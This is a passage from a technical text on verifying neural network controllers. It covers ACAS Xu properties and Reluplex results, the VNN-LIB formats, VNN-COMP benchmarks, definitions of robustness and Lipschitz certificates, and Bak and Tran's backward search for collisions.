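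- **Property 2.** If ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft (about 10.6 miles), v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s and v_int ≤ 60 ft/s, then clear of conflict does not have the highest score. In other words, when the intruder is distant and much slower, clear of conflict is never the worst advisory.
- **Property 3.** If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 ft, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 rad, ψ ≥ 3.10 rad, v_own ≥ 980 ft/s and v_int ≥ 960 ft/s, then clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. This is the head-on encounter.
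- **Property 8.** If ρ ≤ 60,760 ft, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 rad and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200 ft/s, then clear of conflict or weak left has the lowest score. It applies only to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 100 s. The intruder is behind the ownship on the right and flies in nearly the same direction.

Not all ten properties hold:

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
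|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | score for clear of conflict at most 1,500 | 45 | held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | clear of conflict not the worst advisory | 36 | held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | intruder directly ahead and approaching | not clear of conflict | 42 | held on all |
| 4 | intruder directly ahead, flying away but slower than the ownship | not clear of conflict | 42 | held on all |
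| 5 | intruder near and approaching from the left | strong right | 1 | held |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | clear of conflict | 1 | held |
| 7 | τ = 100 s, intruder anywhere | no strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8 | τ = 100 s, previous advisory weak left, intruder behind | clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | failed |
| 9 | intruder near, previous advisory weak right | strong left | 1 | held |
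| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 ft away and not ahead | clear of conflict | 1 | held |

This makes 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved 130 of them, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5. Some proofs took very long, and proving property 6 for a single network took about 50 hours. The proofs also depend on floating-point arithmetic. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

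The failures of properties 2 and 8 had different consequences. Katz and colleagues treat the counterexample to property 8, an input for which the network disagrees with the lookup table, as a fault in the network. It confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

However, a violated property does not always mean that the network is at fault. The 35 failures of property 2 were "later determined to be acceptable behavior". The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may advise another turn even if the intruder is far away. This bias doesn't fully explain the failures, because it accounts for inputs on which clear of conflict isn't the best advisory, while the counterexamples are inputs on which it is the worst of the five.

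### Where the properties come from

Katz and colleagues describe three aims for their properties: the system should not give unnecessary turn advisories, regions with one advisory should not contain stray points with another, and the system should not advise strong turns when τ is high. Some of this is expert intuition about sensible flying, such as the expectation that the system will advise a turn when another aircraft is dead ahead and closing.

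Other properties come from the table that the networks compress. A plot of the best advisory by intruder position consists of large regions, each a single colour. A property can require the same advisory throughout a box inside one of these regions. The plot comes from a finite number of samples, so it can't rule out a wrong advisory between them.

The table is a convenient source, but the network does not necessarily need to match it everywhere. The table stores advisories only for discrete points, and Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform it because the network is continuous. When the two disagree, someone therefore still has to judge which is right.

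The properties cover very little of the input space. Properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply to the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and τ = 0. This network's input space includes distances up to 60,760 ft, all angles, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft/s. The preconditions of the five properties together contain about 0.07% of its volume. Volume is a crude measure because some encounters matter far more than others, but a network could satisfy all five properties and give absurd advice almost everywhere else. Property 7 is the only one that covers a network's whole input space, and Reluplex could not determine whether it holds.

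Some of the preconditions also describe situations in which it is too late for an advisory to help. Under property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time. Property 5 applies at distances of 250 to 400 ft with τ = 0, which already counts as a near mid-air collision under Bak and Tran's definition.

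### The VNN-LIB format

To give a property to a tool, one needs a file format. Most tools read the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the property from a separate text file in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes the violation. In version 1.0, the query for the worked example looks like this:

```
(assert (<= 0.0 X0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (<= 0.9 Y0))
```

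X0 is the first input, Y0 is the first output, and the operator comes before the two things it compares. The first two lines are the precondition and the third is the negated postcondition. Under the third line, y = 0.9 is also a violation, so an "unsatisfiable" result proves slightly more than the original property.

For property 3, the file would contain a range for each of the five inputs, converted from feet and radians to the scaled numbers that the network receives. If Y0 is the score for clear of conflict, the negated postcondition is Y0 ≤ Y1 and Y0 ≤ Y2 and Y0 ≤ Y3 and Y0 ≤ Y4. Property 5 requires strong right, so it is violated if any other advisory has a score at least as low, and the four comparisons in its negated postcondition are joined by "or".

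Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four shortcomings of version 1.0:

- **No formal syntax.** Different tools accept slightly different files.
- **One network only.** A query can refer to a single network with a single input array and a single output array.
- **No number types.** Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many tools analyse them as if they computed with exact real numbers. The file cannot specify which of the two its author means.
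- **No formal semantics.** Nobody has defined exactly which mathematical problem a query stands for, so nobody can prove that a tool answers it correctly.

People worked around the restriction to one network by changing the network. For example, monotonicity compares the network's outputs on two inputs, so checking it required merging two copies of the network into a single file. Roy and colleagues point out that the tool then verifies a different file from the one that runs in the real system. The tool also can't reuse results from one copy when analyzing the other.

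Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 in December 2025 on *vnn-list*, a mailing list for researchers in the field, and Roy and colleagues published its theory in May 2026. A query in the new version first declares one or more networks, each with its inputs and outputs, and then makes assertions about them. A declaration can state that two networks are the same file, or that they have the same structure but different weights, as happens after retraining. To check that the worked example is monotonic, a query declares the same network twice, with inputs z₁ and z₂ and outputs y₁ and y₂, and asserts that 0 ≤ z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ > y₂. These assertions have no solution, since y is 0 up to z = 0.5 and rises from there.

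Version 2.0 can also refer to values in hidden layers. It supports products of variables, which some properties derived from equations of motion need, but not sine or cosine. Every input and output has a number type, such as 32-bit floating point. An author can choose the type "real", which explicitly permits the tool to ignore rounding, but the result may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

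The formal semantics defines a query as the yes-or-no question of whether, given the network files, some assignment of values to the inputs makes all assertions true. Roy and colleagues also wrote the definitions in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to make sure that they are consistent. The definitions are incomplete in one respect, because a network's output depends on what each ONNX operation computes and ONNX has no formal semantics of its own. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to whatever meaning ONNX supplies, so the format doesn't need a new version every time ONNX changes.

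### What the competition verifies

The benchmarks in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, are a good guide to the properties people specify in practice. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, and each instance is one network with one property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 30. The regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, had 3,373 instances in 2026.

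About two thirds of these concern robustness or something close to it. In the largest benchmark, which has 1,080 instances, a network must classify a sentence the same way after small changes to its wording. Most of the others in this group concern images. Some instances are not requirements on any application. To catch errors in the tools, one benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and another hides counterexamples in places where common search methods miss them.

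Control accounts for four benchmarks and 338 instances, or 10% of the regular track:

| Benchmark | Instances | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| acasxu_2023 | 186 | the ten properties above |
| lsnc_relu | 80 | a stability condition for a quadrotor and its controller |
| linearizenn_2024 | 60 | the output of an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear approximation |
| cersyve | 12 | a safety certificate is valid for every state in a bounded region |

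The share of properties that concern the network alone is even smaller, because in the 92 instances from lsnc_relu and cersyve, the file that the tool receives also contains a model of the plant. A few more instances may belong in the count, since another benchmark includes modified ACAS Xu networks among its test cases.

The smaller extended track has three more control benchmarks with 50 instances each, two on ACAS Xu and one on adaptive cruise control. Including them raises the share of control instances to 13% of all 3,618. They are among only four benchmarks in the competition that exist solely in VNN-LIB 2.0, which suggests that version 1.0 was a real obstacle for control. The linearizenn benchmark is further evidence of this. Its postcondition compares the output with a formula in the input, and to express this, its designers had to add a connection to the network that copies the input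 to the output.

The ACAS Xu benchmark differs slightly from the 2017 experiment. It applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, including 15 property-network combinations that Katz and colleagues left out. For properties 3 and 4, Katz and colleagues excluded the three networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and τ of 60 s or more. Clear of conflict may well be the right advisory when the aircraft have at least a minute until they lose vertical separation, and a violation on one of these networks would not be a fault. The time limit is now 116 seconds per instance.

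The tools have become much stronger. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate is for competition benchmarks, and the researchers who choose them often filter out instances that are too easy and set time limits that suit current tools. Still, for small controllers such as the ACAS Xu networks, writing a useful property is probably a bigger problem today than checking it.

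The results can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN on one instance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They have no comparable check for proofs, and requiring tools to produce verifiable ones remains a long-term goal.

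Even checking a counterexample depends on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. In the worked example, "y ≤ 0.8 for z between 0 and 1" is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, z = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample because it gives y = 0.8001. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the precondition exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overrule another tool's proof.

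## Robustness as an input-output property

Robustness to small input changes is the input-output property that researchers verify most often, partly because they can state it without knowing what the network is for. It has several precise definitions, which are not equivalent.

### Robustness around one input

Local robustness needs a reference input z₀ and a radius ε. For a classifier, which chooses one of several classes, it requires:

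for every z: if ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε, then N gives z the same class as z₀.

Here ‖z − z₀‖ is the distance between the inputs. Verification tools usually measure it as the largest change in any single component, so the "ball" of radius ε around z₀ is a box. The formula quantifies over z only. Because z₀ has a known class, the postcondition is an ordinary comparison of outputs.

The output of many controllers is a number, such as a steering angle, and has no class. For these one can limit how much the output changes:

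for every z: if ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(z) − N(z₀)‖ ≤ δ.

The Lipschitz condition makes the limit proportional to the change in the input:

for every z: if ‖z − z₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖N(z) − N(z₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖z − z₀‖.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, y = ReLU(2z − 1) − ReLU(z − 0.8), shows the difference. Its output is 0 up to z = 0.5, rises with slope 2 until z = 0.8, and then rises with slope 1. At z₀ = 0.6 the output is 0.2, and for inputs within ε = 0.1 of z₀ it stays between 0 and 0.4, so it changes by at most δ = 0.2. The Lipschitz condition holds with L = 2. Suppose an output above 0.3 means "turn" and any other output means "no turn", so the boundary is at z = 0.65. For ε = 0.1, the class is then robust at z₀ = 0.5 but not at z₀ = 0.6, because z = 0.7 is across the boundary.

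*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) shows which definitions of robustness imply which others. The Lipschitz condition implies the bounded change with δ = L·ε. The converse fails because an output that jumps by 0.1 when the input moves by 0.001 can satisfy the bounded change with δ = 0.1, but its Lipschitz constant L is at least 100.

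Limiting how much a network's output can change does not guarantee that its class stays the same, or vice versa. Suppose a network is 51% sure that a handwritten digit is a 7. If a small change to the image raises this to 91%, the class stays the same even though the output changes a lot. If the change lowers it to 49%, the class may switch to 9 although the output barely changes. Casadio and colleagues therefore advise against class robustness wherever reference inputs may lie close to a boundary between classes. ACAS Xu has the same problem when two advisories have almost equal scores.

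They also trained small networks on images of clothing and traffic signs, and checked 200 test images from each set with the verifier Marabou:

| Property verified | Ordinary training | Trained for bounded change | Trained for the Lipschitz condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 1.5% / 0.5% | 2.0% / 3.0% | 34.0% / 4.5% |
| Bounded change | 0.5% / 0% | 65.8% / 24.0% | 100% / 97.0% |
| Lipschitz condition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

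In each cell, the first figure is for clothing and the second for traffic signs. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. But they set ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10, so the Lipschitz condition allowed the output to change by at most 1, while the bounded-change condition allowed 10. Some of the improvement may come from this stricter limit rather than from the Lipschitz form.

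*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) applies a similar check to a controller, around each point in its training data. It also replaces the Lipschitz condition with a limit on the change in output, δ = L/ε, which grows as the ball's radius ε shrinks. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit allows a change of 10, while the Lipschitz condition allows at most 0.1, so a proof of the weaker property may mean very little.

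### Robustness over all pairs of inputs

Global robustness has no reference input. The simplest version quantifies over all pairs in an input domain D:

for every z₁ and z₂ in D: if ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ ε, then N gives z₁ and z₂ the same class.

If D is a box, no classifier that uses more than one class on D can satisfy this requirement. A straight line within D connects any two inputs with different classes, and it can be divided into steps of at most ε. Under the requirement, the class cannot change at any step, so both inputs must have the same class, which is a contradiction. If each component has a range of width 1 and ε is 0.01, at most 100 steps are needed.

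One solution is to limit how much the scores change but allow the class to change. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) requires each score to change by less than δ whenever two inputs are at most ε apart. (The paper uses δ for the distance between inputs and ε for the change in score.) The walk no longer leads to a contradiction, because small changes can add up. With δ = 0.02, 100 steps allow each score to change by almost 2 in total.

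*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) keeps the requirement on the class but applies it only to inputs that the network classifies with confidence above a threshold, and computes the lowest threshold for which the requirement holds. Researchers have not settled on one definition of robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several and calls for further work on a precise one.

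The definitions differ in what they quantify over and in what counts as a violation:

| Property | Quantified over | Reference input | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local (class, bounded change or Lipschitz) | every input within ε of z₀ | needed | one input |
| Global, class or bounded change | every pair of inputs at most ε apart | none | a pair of inputs |
| Global Lipschitz | every pair of inputs | none | a pair of inputs |

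Global robustness is therefore a hyperproperty, and checking it means comparing two runs of the network.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, show how to check such a property with a tool that accepts only ordinary preconditions and postconditions. They combine two copies of N with two small auxiliary networks:

1. The first auxiliary network receives an input z from D and a shift s, each component of which is between −ε and ε. It outputs the pair z and z + s. If z + s lies outside D, it moves z + s to the nearest point inside.
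2. Each copy of N processes one input of the pair.
3. The second auxiliary network subtracts the largest difference between the two outputs from δ.

The final number is at least 0 exactly when the pair satisfies the bound. Global robustness of N is therefore an input-output property of the combined network, namely that the output is at least 0 for every z in D and every allowed shift s. The auxiliary networks need no training and introduce no approximation error, because ReLU neurons compute maxima exactly, using max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and minima and absolute values can be written in terms of maxima.

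For the two-neuron network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the lowest output of the combined network is 0, so the property holds. With δ = 0.15, the combined network outputs −0.05 at z = 0.6 and s = 0.1, so the property fails, and the inputs 0.6 and 0.7 are a counterexample. For the Lipschitz condition, the second auxiliary network also receives the two inputs and computes L times the distance between them, minus the difference in the outputs.

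Boetius and Leue did not test the method experimentally. The combined network is harder to verify than N because it has twice as many neurons, and because z ranges over all of D, a tool can fix fewer of them as active or inactive in advance. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Boetius and Leue cite later, specialised methods as evidence that verifying global properties has become feasible.

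### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

A global Lipschitz bound gives a quick test of local robustness at any input. Suppose a network's highest score is 5, its second highest is 3, and each score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.05, the highest score can't fall below 4.5 and no other score can rise above 3.5, so the class can't change. Within a radius of 0.15, the top two scores could reach 3.5 and 4.5, so the test is inconclusive. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a radius obtained for one input a certificate. It distinguishes certification, in which a program returns such a radius directly, from running a separate verification algorithm.

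Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build this test into the network. They add an "abstain" class, which the network outputs whenever the test is inconclusive, and redefine global robustness so that two nearby inputs may have different classes only if at least one class is "abstain". The test needs a radius of only ε/2 to guarantee this for inputs at most ε apart, because their midpoint is within ε/2 of both. If the network abstains on neither input, both have the same class as the midpoint.

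How well the test works depends on how tight the bound is. Leino and colleagues compute the bound by multiplying the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. For the two-neuron network this gives √5 · √2 ≈ 3.2, although the steepest slope is 2. The bound for an ordinary deep network is often far too large to certify anything, so they train the network with the test built in, which penalises unnecessary steepness. On handwritten digits, their network was both correct and certified on 63% of the images at a radius of 1.58 in straight-line distance.

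In a control loop, something else has to choose the action when the network abstains. The network would abstain near the boundaries between advisories, and an encounter that calls for a change of advisory usually has to cross one.

### The physical meaning of ε

In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network, with radii from 0.01 to 0.1. These numbers have no units and presumably refer to the scaled inputs, since 0.1 ft would be a negligible change in distance. If the embedding divides each quantity by the width of its range, the radii mean:

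| ε | Distance | Angles | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 608 ft | 3.6° | 11 ft/s | 12 ft/s |
| 0.025 | 1,519 ft | 9° | 27.5 ft/s | 30 ft/s |
| 0.05 | 3,038 ft | 18° | 55 ft/s | 60 ft/s |
| 0.1 | 6,076 ft | 36° | 110 ft/s | 120 ft/s |

Other scaling constants would change these figures in proportion. Even the smallest radius is larger than the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. For a reference input with the intruder 1,100 ft away, the ball for ε = 0.01 includes inputs with the intruder anywhere from 492 ft away, which is under the 500 ft threshold, to 1,708 ft away. All the inputs can also change at once within the ball.

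Katz and colleagues proved robustness at three of the five points for every radius. At the other two they found violations at 0.05 and above but none at 0.025. These violations are not clearly faults, because at ε = 0.05 an intruder directly ahead can move to 18 degrees left or right of the ownship's nose, and there may well be good reason for a collision avoidance system to treat the two cases differently. Katz and colleagues expect acceptable radii to differ from point to point.

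The companion paper on adversarial robustness tested whether an ACAS Xu network's scores stay within a set bound when the input moves up to 0.018 (about 1,094 ft and 6.5 degrees) from each of five points. Three points passed with an allowed change in score of 0.01, four with 0.02 and all five with 0.03. The result therefore depends on both the radius and the allowed change, and a change in score is harder to interpret than a distance in feet. The slowest proof took more than ten hours on one machine.

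A robustness result can mislead if the radius is too small or too large. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a proof for a negligible radius doesn't reflect the network's real robustness, and that the output may reasonably change within a large radius.

The accuracy of a controller's sensors is a better starting point for choosing ε. If the measured distance can be wrong by 50 ft and the measured angles by 2 degrees, the scaled radii are about 0.0008 and 0.0056. No single ε describes both, but a precondition can give each input its own range.

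The distance between scaled inputs can also be large when the physical change is small. In the encounter from the first section, the relative heading went from 3.142 to −3.089 rad during a 3 degree turn. The scaled input changed by 0.99, so no ball of reasonable radius around the first heading contains the second. Covering the turn takes an extra box on the other side of the jump from π to −π.

Casadio and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant L the hardest parameter to interpret, because it is unclear what it means for class probabilities to change by at most twice the distance between two images. L is easier to interpret for controllers. If the input is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres and the output is a steering angle in degrees, L is in degrees per metre, and an engineer may be able to judge what value is reasonable.

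### When robustness is the right requirement

Robustness is a suitable specification when something, for example sensor noise, weather that degrades an image, or an attacker, changes the network's input while the situation itself stays the same. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) treat the attacker as the environment E in the usual verification scheme. They specify which altered inputs the attacker may use, how far these may be from the original, and what change in the output counts as a success. An attack can succeed by this definition without affecting how a vehicle drives.

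If an intruder really is 608 ft closer, on the other hand, the pilot would want the system to take notice.

Robustness is also useful when nobody can write down the correct output. Katz and colleagues present it as a property that is desirable for every network, so it can be used even when there is no specific requirement. An engineer who cannot define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels can still require that adding a little noise to an image not stop the network from detecting a pedestrian it had detected before.

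Checking robustness, like checking any input-output property, doesn't require a plant model. A company that sells the same pedestrian detector to several car makers can check the detector's robustness without knowing how any of the cars brake.

### Reference data as a specification

The reference inputs for local robustness usually come from a dataset. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) call this "data as specification" and object that it leaves most inputs uncovered, including most of those the network will receive.

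Their evidence comes mainly from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured the distance between every two images of the same digit, where distance is the largest change in any single pixel. Even the closest pairs were well over 0.05 apart. The largest radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, so a ball of that size around one image contains no other image of the same digit in the dataset. Distances can be this large because moving a pen stroke slightly can turn a white pixel black.

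Enlarging the balls doesn't solve the problem, because a ball large enough to contain a test image can also contain images that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 and an altered version, at a distance of 0.2, that the network classifies as an 8. The network can therefore pass only if the ball around this training image has a radius below 0.2, but a test image whose closest training image is this one lies further away than that. They report that balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

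They propose using the network's own neurons in the specification. A neural activation pattern for a digit lists the neurons that are active and those that are inactive for nearly all training images of that digit. The precondition is that an input follows the pattern, however far it is from the training data, and the postcondition is that the network classifies the input as that digit. For the digit 1, they included each neuron that was in the same state for at least 99% of the training images of a 1. They then used Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern.

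The paper's abstract gives 84% for MNIST, but that figure applies only to this digit. For the other nine, between 71% and 82% of the test images follow the corresponding pattern. In a second experiment with small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues used both a pattern and a ball. They took seven inputs on which the network was known not to be robust at the competition's radius of 0.012. With patterns based on 90% of the training images, they proved robustness for three of the seven at a radius of 0.12, but only against one wrong class per image.

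Activation patterns cover far more real images than balls do, but they make the specification depend on the network being verified. Retraining changes the neurons, so the pattern has to be extracted again. The proof also does not show that every image of a 1 follows the pattern, or that every image that follows it looks like a 1.

The objection about coverage also applies to control networks. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but covering its scaled input space would take 312.5 million balls with ε = 0.01. Many of these balls would contain a boundary between advisories, where class robustness should fail.

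A proof is worth less when the specification covers few inputs, but such a specification can still reveal faults, because a single counterexample is valid however few other inputs are covered. The ordinarily trained networks of Casadio and colleagues kept the same class throughout the ball for at most 1.5% of the images. Versions with 100 neurons in the first layer instead of 30 classify about 90% of test images correctly, so accuracy tests alone would not have revealed this weakness. Checking property 8 of ACAS Xu, which concerns one region of one network's inputs, likewise confirmed a discrepancy that led to plans for retraining.

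## Why neither kind of specification implies the other

A network can satisfy a strict robustness requirement and still drive its plant into an unsafe state, while a network that fails every sensible robustness requirement can keep its plant out of unsafe states. Plants with a single state variable are enough to prove both claims.

### Two counterexamples with one state variable

The plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) is unstable, because without control its state doubles at every step. Suppose that it starts between −1 and 1 and that states beyond ±2 are unsafe. The controller is u = −0.9x, which two ReLU neurons can compute exactly. When the input changes, the output changes by only 90% of that amount, so the controller satisfies the global Lipschitz condition with L = 0.9. In closed loop, however,

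x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 0.9x(t) = 1.1x(t).

The state grows by 10% a step. From x = 1 it reaches 1.95 after seven steps and 2.14 after eight, which is unsafe.

No other controller with L below 1 can make this plant safe. If two trajectories are a distance D apart, the plant doubles this distance, while the control actions differ by at most L·D, so after one step the trajectories are at least (2 − L)·D apart. When L is below 1, the distance keeps growing, so the two trajectories can't both stay between −2 and 2. At most one starting state can therefore stay safe forever. The controller u = −1.5x is less robust, with L = 1.5, but it is safe because it halves the state at every step.

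The opposite case occurs with the stable plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), which also starts between −1 and 1. States beyond ±1 are unsafe. The controller is u = −1000x, clipped to the range from −0.4 to 0.4. Moving x from −0.0004 to 0.0004 changes the output from 0.4 to −0.4, which is the controller's whole range. But if x is between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 away from zero. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an inductive invariant, and the plant is safe for unlimited time.

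This controller would be unacceptable in a car because it soon alternates between full left and full right, making x jump between about −0.27 and 0.27. The plant property allows this because it limits only x. The proof doesn't depend on the sensor's accuracy, since the output is always within 0.4 of zero, whatever the sensor measures.

Both examples use robustness, but the argument also applies to other input-output properties, because none of them contains f. Conversely, a plant property does not constrain the network's output on inputs that never arise. For example, the controller of the stable plant could output anything at x = 3.

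For a given plant, an input-output property can be strong enough to guarantee safety. On the stable plant, keeping the network's output within ±0.5 for every state within ±1 guarantees safety. The same property doesn't guarantee safety on the unstable plant, because the controller u = 0 satisfies it and lets the state go from 1 to 4 in two steps.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks are a real case in which the networks had good properties but the system was unsafe. Katz and colleagues had proved that all five networks used when both aircraft are at the same altitude satisfy properties 3 and 4, which require a turn when the intruder is directly ahead. Bak and Tran then looked for collisions with the same networks in closed loop.

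The ideal assumptions make the problem as easy as possible for the system. A real system must handle worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under ideal ones. The assumptions also make any collision easier to interpret, since sensor noise, a slow pilot or an evasive intruder can't be the cause.

Bak and Tran search backwards from collisions. The usual difficulty in backward analysis is finding all network inputs that lead to a given advisory. They avoid it with state quantisation, which means rounding the state before the network receives it. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to steps of 500 ft, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. Any region then contains a finite number of possible inputs, so the tool can run the network on each one. It does not have to analyse individual neurons, so the network's size and type hardly matter.

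The search has four steps:

1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin and flying east. The pieces differ in the ownship's position and heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout or one is climbing or descending towards the other. This gives 1,267,200 pieces.
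2. For each piece, compute the set of states one second earlier. At a constant turn rate, the motion over one second is a linear function of the state, which the tool can invert exactly.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in this earlier set, and keep only the states in which the system would really have given the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If one of them has the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, there is a path from a permitted starting state to a collision. If no states remain, no encounter can end in this piece.

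A path found in this way leads to a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then simulate the original system, without rounding, from the same starting state to check whether the aircraft still collide. If they don't, Bak and Tran halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system. However, safety of the rounded system does not imply safety of the original.

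The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happens without rounding. The paper describes four in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get away |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | the advisories steer the ownship into the intruder's path |
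| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | the system keeps advising a right turn for too long while the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. If the ownship had flown straight on, the aircraft would have missed each other by more than 4,000 ft, as calculated from the starting values in the paper. Instead, the system advises a weak right turn when they are about 54,500 ft apart, and then only right turns until the ownship has turned by almost 90 degrees. The trace ends after 61 seconds with the aircraft 254 ft apart.

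None of the ten network properties rules out this behaviour. Property 6, which Katz and colleagues proved for the same network that advises the first right turn, requires the network to advise clear of conflict when the intruder is at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead. But it applies only when the intruder's heading is also almost exactly opposite to the ownship's, and in the tail chase the two headings differ by only 17 degrees when the turn begins.

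The late turn is harder to attribute to the network, which advises a turn at the first opportunity. Bak and Tran suggest either adding a "do not turn" advisory or extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining. Either would change the system's design, and checking the existing network against its table would not have shown that such a change was needed.

The tail chase also exposes a weakness in a common measure of collision risk. Evaluators simulate many encounters with and without the avoidance system and compare the number of near mid-air collisions. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one scores very well on this measure, but the comparison does not reveal the collision it caused. Regulators need to know about that collision to decide whether it is acceptable.

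### What the proof and the simulations add

Bak and Tran next looked for a range of speeds in which the system is safe. Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so they restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and used finer rounding, with steps of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. The tool checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system is safe in this range, which is roughly 680 to 820 mph, faster than most unmanned aircraft fly. The proof would apply directly to a real controller only if the controller included the rounding. Bak and Tran think including it could be attractive for certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

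The fast-ownship collision found in the original system occurs just below this range, at 964 ft/s. It is marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, 1.5 ft inside the limit.

Bak and Tran also compared their search with random simulation. An earlier evaluation of the compressed networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. It could not show whether the noise or the system itself caused the collisions. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each without noise, sampling uniformly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

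Random simulation would thus have revealed that the system is unsafe at a constant altitude. But it was much worse at finding unusual cases:

| Vertical motion | Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude throughout | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Each simulation figure comes from 150 million encounters. An engineer with only the simulations might have wrongly concluded that an ownship faster than 500 ft/s is safe.

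### Proofs for smaller sets of encounters

A system that allows a collision at one pair of speeds may still be safe at others. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved a plant property for HorizontalCAS, a simplified system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. It has the same five advisories but smaller networks, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each. The ownship always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, so speed is not an input.

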